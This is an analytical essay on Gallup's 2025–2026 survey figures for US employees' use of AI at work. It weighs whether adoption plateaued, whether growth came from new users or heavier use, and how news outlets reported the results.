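The six-point jump between February and May 2026 could in principle mean only that more people had heard about tools their employer already had. Kemp argues that it was real growth because the share answering “don't know” stayed at one in five while fewer people said no. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because the “don't know” share would also have stayed the same if some people had moved from “no” to “don't know” while just as many moved from “don't know” to “yes”.

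### Correlation and cause

Employees are far more likely to use AI if their employer has adopted it. Makridis found that, among private-sector employees at AI-adopting organizations in the fourth quarter of 2025, 94% used AI if their managers actively supported it and 76% did if support was low. If about three in ten had active support, about 81% of employees at these organizations used AI. For national use to be 46%, only about a quarter of all other employees could have used it, or about a sixth using Makridis's lower national figures.

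If an employer's decision to adopt AI caused the whole of this difference, the 11-point rise in organizational adoption between November 2025 and August 2026 would have added about six points to total use, close to the seven points it gained. Employers may therefore have driven the growth, but this estimate depends on that causal assumption.

The timing does not fit so well. Between August 2025 and February 2026, organizational adoption rose by four percentage points and total use by five. Over the next six months, organizational adoption rose by eight points and total use by only three. Many employees seem to have started using AI before their employers adopted it, which agrees with Kemp's remark that organizational adoption had lagged behind individual use. Some employers may have bought AI tools because their staff were already using free ones. But new tools can take months to reach employees,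 so the 2026 rollouts may still bring in more users.

Employers that adopt AI also tend to have the work best suited to it. Employees of a software company and a restaurant chain would use AI at different rates even if neither employer bought AI tools. Comparing the two groups therefore exaggerates how much providing the tools increases use.

Evidence about managers has the same weakness. On its running page, Gallup calls manager support “the strongest driver of widespread adoption”, but its figures compare employees who have such support with those who do not. Managers whose teams have obvious uses for AI have more reason to encourage it. Jones (2026) reported for Gallup in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users were more likely to already hold high-quality jobs, which may well come with more supportive managers anyway.

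Even if support raises AI use, it seems to matter more for how often people use AI than for whether they use it at all.

| Employees at AI-adopting organizations, Q4 2025 | Low manager support | High manager support | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector, total use | 76% | 94% | 18 |
| Private sector, frequent use | 44% | 80% | 36 |
| Public sector, total use | 78% | 88% | 10 |
| Public sector, frequent use | 37% | 65% | 28 |

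In both sectors, more than three-quarters of employees without much support from their managers were using AI. Weak manager support is therefore a poor explanation for a halt in growth in the number of users, though it could explain why many people use AI only occasionally. Support has also become more common, with the share of employees at AI-adopting organizations who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use rising from 28% in 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

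Makridis also found that employees who said their organization had communicated a clear plan for AI were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex, race and education. The link was much stronger than for trust in leaders, useful feedback or any other workplace practice in the analysis. Only 26% of all employees reported such a plan in August 2026, so if the link were causal, employers could raise frequent use a great deal by communicating one.

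Makridis calls this comparison “descriptive”, with good reason. The main analysis does not adjust for occupation or industry. Frequent users are also more likely to notice and remember what their employer says about AI. College graduates were about ten points more likely than others to report a clear plan, which suggests that the response depends partly on who is answering. Following people who changed employers is a better test, and Makridis does this, but to study burnout, engagement and job satisfaction rather than the decision to use AI.

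An employer could answer the question for its own staff by giving randomly chosen teams AI tools or manager training first, then comparing them with the teams still waiting. Without such evidence, Gallup's figures are a much more reliable guide to which workplaces have high AI use than to what would persuade the remaining non-users to start.

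## What Gallup's 2026 surveys showed

Gallup has published three more surveys since the flat quarter. Total use reached 50% in February 2026, 52% in May and 53% in August. If adoption had levelled off in late 2025, or if only existing users had been using AI more, total use should have stayed close to 46%.

### What each reading implied

Nobody who commented on the late-2025 figures gave a numerical forecast. TechRadar came closest, suggesting that existing users would use AI more often before many others started using it. But extending the earlier trends by three quarters gives a rough figure for August 2026 under each interpretation.

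- **Adoption had levelled off:** total use stays at about 46%. Frequent use could still grow, but in the simplest case it stays at 26%.
- **Use was deepening without spreading:** total use stays at about 46% while frequent use keeps rising by three points a quarter, as it did in the fourth quarter. Occasional users shrink from 20% of employees to 11%.
- **Use was still spreading:** total use grows at its earlier pace, which averaged 2.5 points a quarter from 2023 to the end of 2025 and 3.2 points from mid-2024. About the same proportion of users as before are frequent users.

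| August 2026 | Total use | Frequent use | Occasional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| If adoption had levelled off | 46% | 26% | 20% |
| If use was deepening without spreading | 46% | 35% | 11% |
| If use was still spreading | 53% to 56% | 30% to 31% | 23% to 24% |
| Gallup's result | 53% | 32% | 21% |

Total use was seven points above the level that the first two readings implied. That gap is about five times the margin of error for a change between two surveys, so chance can't explain it. The third reading fit the results best, though total use was at the low end of the range it implied. Frequent use was slightly higher than it would have been if AI had only spread to new users, so existing users were probably also using it more.

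### The results

Kemp reported that 23,717 employees took the February survey, which ran from the 4th to the 19th. The margin of error was 0.9 percentage points, according to Hoodline's *Half of U.S. Workers Still Ghost AI* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Kemp's article on the May results and Gallup's running page for August give neither sample sizes nor exact dates. The calculations below assume that the May and August samples were about as large as the earlier ones.

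| Survey | Total use | Frequent use | Daily use | Occasional use | Once a year or less, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| November 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 20% | 54% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 22% | 50% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 22% | 48% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 21% | 47% |

One percentage point is about 1.6 million employees, according to Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates*. The seven-point rise since November therefore amounts to about 11 million more users.

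Some of them had probably used AI before. About 5% of employees used it once a year or less in November. Even if all of those employees had moved up into total use, about two of the seven points would still have come from people who had never used AI at work or had only just joined the workforce.

### The rebound in February

Total use rose by four percentage points between November and February. The margin of error for that change is about 1.3 points, so the true rise was probably between 2.7 and 5.3 points. Rounding could have exaggerated the rise by up to one point, which would lower the bottom of that range to 1.7. The fourth quarter of 2025 was therefore not the start of a lasting halt in growth.

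Growth in late 2025 may also have been slightly faster than it looked. An unusually low result in November would explain both the flat quarter and some of the rebound. If the true figure for November was 47% rather than 46%, total use rose by two points and then three, instead of one and then four. Either way, it rose by five points over the two quarters, or 2.5 a quarter, which equals the average since 2023.

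The January headlines were also out of date when they appeared. Gallup had finished its fourth-quarter survey on 13 November, more than ten weeks before TechRadar wrote that adoption could be "flatlining". Gallup began its next survey eight days after the article, so most of the four-point rise had probably already happened when the article appeared.

TechRadar covered the February results very differently. *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* said the share of workers using AI had gone over “the critical point for the first time”. The piece was by a different writer and didn't mention the earlier article or explain why growth had returned.

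It also misreported the longer trend, saying that use was up 21% from three years before. That figure was the level of total use in 2023, and the increase since then was 29 percentage points.

A tipping point usually means a level beyond which change speeds up or sustains itself. Nothing in Gallup's figures suggests that 50% is such a level. Total use grew by only two points in the quarter after it reached 50%, and by one point in the next. The margin of error was almost a point, so the true share in February may have been slightly under half.

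Other outlets drew opposite headlines from the same survey. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026) called 50% a new benchmark and noted that daily use had risen for two quarters in a row. Hoodline's headline focused on the other half of the workforce, who used AI once a year at most. Both were accurate, but neither was about the change since November, the figure relevant to whether adoption had stalled.

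### Where the growth in frequent use came from

Frequent use rose by six percentage points between November 2025 and August 2026. This rise can be divided between breadth and depth using the same calculation as for the flat quarter.

- **Breadth:** total use rose by 7 points, and on average 58.5% of users were frequent, which gives 4.1 points.
- **Depth:** the frequent share of users rose from 56.5% to 60.4%, and total use averaged 49.5%, which gives 1.9 points.

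Depth accounted for five-sixths of the rise in the flat quarter, but breadth accounted for about two-thirds of it over the next nine months. Because the figures are rounded, breadth's true share in those nine months could be anywhere from half to almost all of the growth.

The balance changed a good deal from quarter to quarter, though.

| Period | Rise in frequent use, in points | From breadth | From depth |
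|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| February to May 2026 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| May to August 2026 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In the winter, all of the growth in frequent use came from breadth (more workers using AI). TechRadar made its forecast near the end of that period, when the opposite of what it predicted was probably already happening. By the summer, most of the growth came from depth (users using AI more often), as it had in late 2025. These figures are rough because rounding matters more over a single quarter. But frequent use grew steadily while growth in total use slowed, so depth must have accounted for more of the growth.

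The result also depends on the starting point. If Gallup's November figure for total use was too low, measuring from November exaggerates the role of breadth. Between August 2025 and August 2026, frequent use rose by nine points. Breadth (more workers using AI) and depth (users turning to it more often) each accounted for about 4.5 points of that rise.

Daily use shows a little more deepening. It rose four points between November and August, about two because more people used AI and about two because the share of users who used it daily rose from 26% to 30%.

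The share of occasional users hardly changed. It was 20% in November, 22% in February and May, and 21% in August. If frequent use had grown to 32% without any increase in total use, the share of occasional users would have fallen to 14%. Instead, about as many people joined this group as left it. Some new AI users probably started as occasional users and replaced others who had become frequent users, although Gallup's totals don't track individuals.

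### Did adoption speed up?

Several accounts of the 2026 surveys describe AI adoption as accelerating. *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), an article in the South African publication The Common Sense, called it "real and accelerating". Gallup also used the word in the title of its article on employee engagement.

Growth in individual use did not speed up. Total use rose by six points between May and November 2025 and by another six between November and May 2026. Growth in frequent use slowed from seven points to four, and growth in daily use from four points to three. Organizational adoption did speed up, rising by nine points between November and May after hardly moving in the autumn. Gallup's title may refer to that increase.

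Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) described the May figures as a steady increase, which is closer to the truth.

### The shrinking gains

The evidence has shifted somewhat toward a plateau since February. Total use rose four percentage points in the first survey of 2026, two in the second and one in the third, while frequent use rose two points each time. The latest quarter's results are therefore much like those of the late-2025 survey that started the debate.

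The drop from four points to one is larger than its margin of error of about two points. But rounding could account for up to two points of the drop, so the evidence that growth slowed during 2026 is good but not conclusive. The three gains also shrank as a share of the employees who were not yet users, from about 7% to 4% and then 2%, so a shrinking pool of non-users doesn't explain the drop.

*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that generative AI use for work had reached 45.2% by May in the Real-Time Population Survey. Growth slowed from 3.4 percentage points in the November survey to 1.8 in May. That difference is well within the survey's margin of error, so it would be weak evidence of a slowdown on its own, but Gallup's gains also shrank.

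Comparing the same month in different years removes any seasonal effect, such as fewer people working normal hours in August.

| Twelve months to | Total use | Frequent use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | +13 points | +7 | +4 |
| May 2026 | +12 points | +11 | +7 |
| August 2026 | +8 points | +9 | +6 |

Annual growth in total use was almost the same in each of the two years to May 2026. It then fell by a third in a single quarter, because the one-point gain of summer 2026 replaced the five-point gain of summer 2025 in the comparison. The size of that fall depends heavily on the August 2025 survey, whose result may have been too high. If the true figure that month was 44%, total use grew by nine points in the year to August 2026.

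Eight or nine points a year is still fast growth. Total use gained only six points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, when few people would have said that adoption was levelling off.

The season alone can't explain the latest slow quarter. Total use rose by five points between May and August 2025, but by one point over the same months in 2026, and any seasonal effect should have appeared in both years.

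### A slow quarter or a limit?

Three rounded numbers are a poor basis for a forecast. If each gain continued to be half as large as the one before, total use would never get past 54%, but the same reasoning would have failed a year ago. Total use rose five points in the third quarter of 2025 and one point in the fourth. If each later gain had also been a fifth of the previous one, total use would have stopped just above 46%, yet Gallup's next survey put it at 50%.

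The most recent gain is also too small to interpret on its own. The margin of error is about 1.3 points, so total use may have risen by more than two points between May and August, or not at all.

The share of firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, rose by almost three percentage points that summer. This is only indirect evidence about workers, who may have been using AI before their firms did, but it would be odd for adoption among workers to stop just as more employers were starting.

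The evidence so far best supports the view that total use is still growing, but more slowly than in the year to May 2026. It could level off in the mid-50s in percentage terms, though by May there was no obvious group of workers among whom growth had been exhausted. Growth in frequent use has also slowed, though less so recently. Frequent use rose four percentage points in the third quarter of 2025, three in the fourth and two in each quarter since.

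### Two other surveys from 2026

On 6 October 2026, Jones published results from a study of job quality by Gallup, the nonprofit Jobs for the Future and the Families & Workers Fund, a philanthropic organization. The study is separate from Gallup's workforce survey, but its results look like a fall in AI use. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that 28% of employees in the study used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. In Gallup's August workforce survey, 32% used AI frequently and 47% were not counted as users.

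The difference in frequency categories can't explain this gap, because it should have had the opposite effect. “At least weekly” includes people who use AI once a week, whereas Gallup's frequent users use it a few times a week. And the 47% includes people who use AI once a year or less, who would presumably not say they had never used it.

Timing is a more likely explanation. Chalfant describes a two-year study, so employees probably answered well before its publication in October. The study's results are close to those of the workforce surveys in November 2025 and February 2026. Frequent use was 26% in the first survey and 28% in the second, while 54% and then 50% of employees weren't counted in total use. The wording may also have contributed, since people report less use when asked about a recent period than when asked how often they generally do something. Either way, the 28% doesn't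 belong at the end of Gallup's quarterly series, because it would suggest a four-point drop that probably didn't happen.

A Northeastern University survey agrees better with Gallup's August figures. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults across the country in summer 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month. As expected, this falls between Gallup's 32% for use a few times a week and its 53% for use a few times a year. The match is only approximate because the Northeastern survey also includes self-employed and gig workers, whom Gallup leaves out.

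Their results also show that Gallup's top answer, "daily", can include workers who save very different amounts of time. Only 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

### What the next survey could settle

Gallup had not published its autumn 2026 results by 25 November, when its list of workplace research included no usage figures more recent than August's. Its newest article on AI at work was Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, in which frequent users said they had spent less time searching and writing since they started using AI. Gallup published its autumn 2025 results on 25 January 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review, so the next figures may come out in late January 2027.

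If total use is 55% or more, it will have risen by at least two points since August, more than the margin of error, and the summer of 2026 will look like another slow quarter. If it is 53% or less, it will have gained a point or less in two consecutive quarters for the first time since Gallup began asking every quarter. A result of 54% would leave open whether use is levelling off.

Even a second slow quarter would not establish a plateau, because AI use was flat last autumn just before the largest gain of the past twelve months. Gallup has asked the question in February only once, so nobody knows whether people tend to report more AI use in that month. The February 2027 survey would help show whether they do. If total use is still at about 53% then, the case for a plateau will be much stronger than it was in January 2026.
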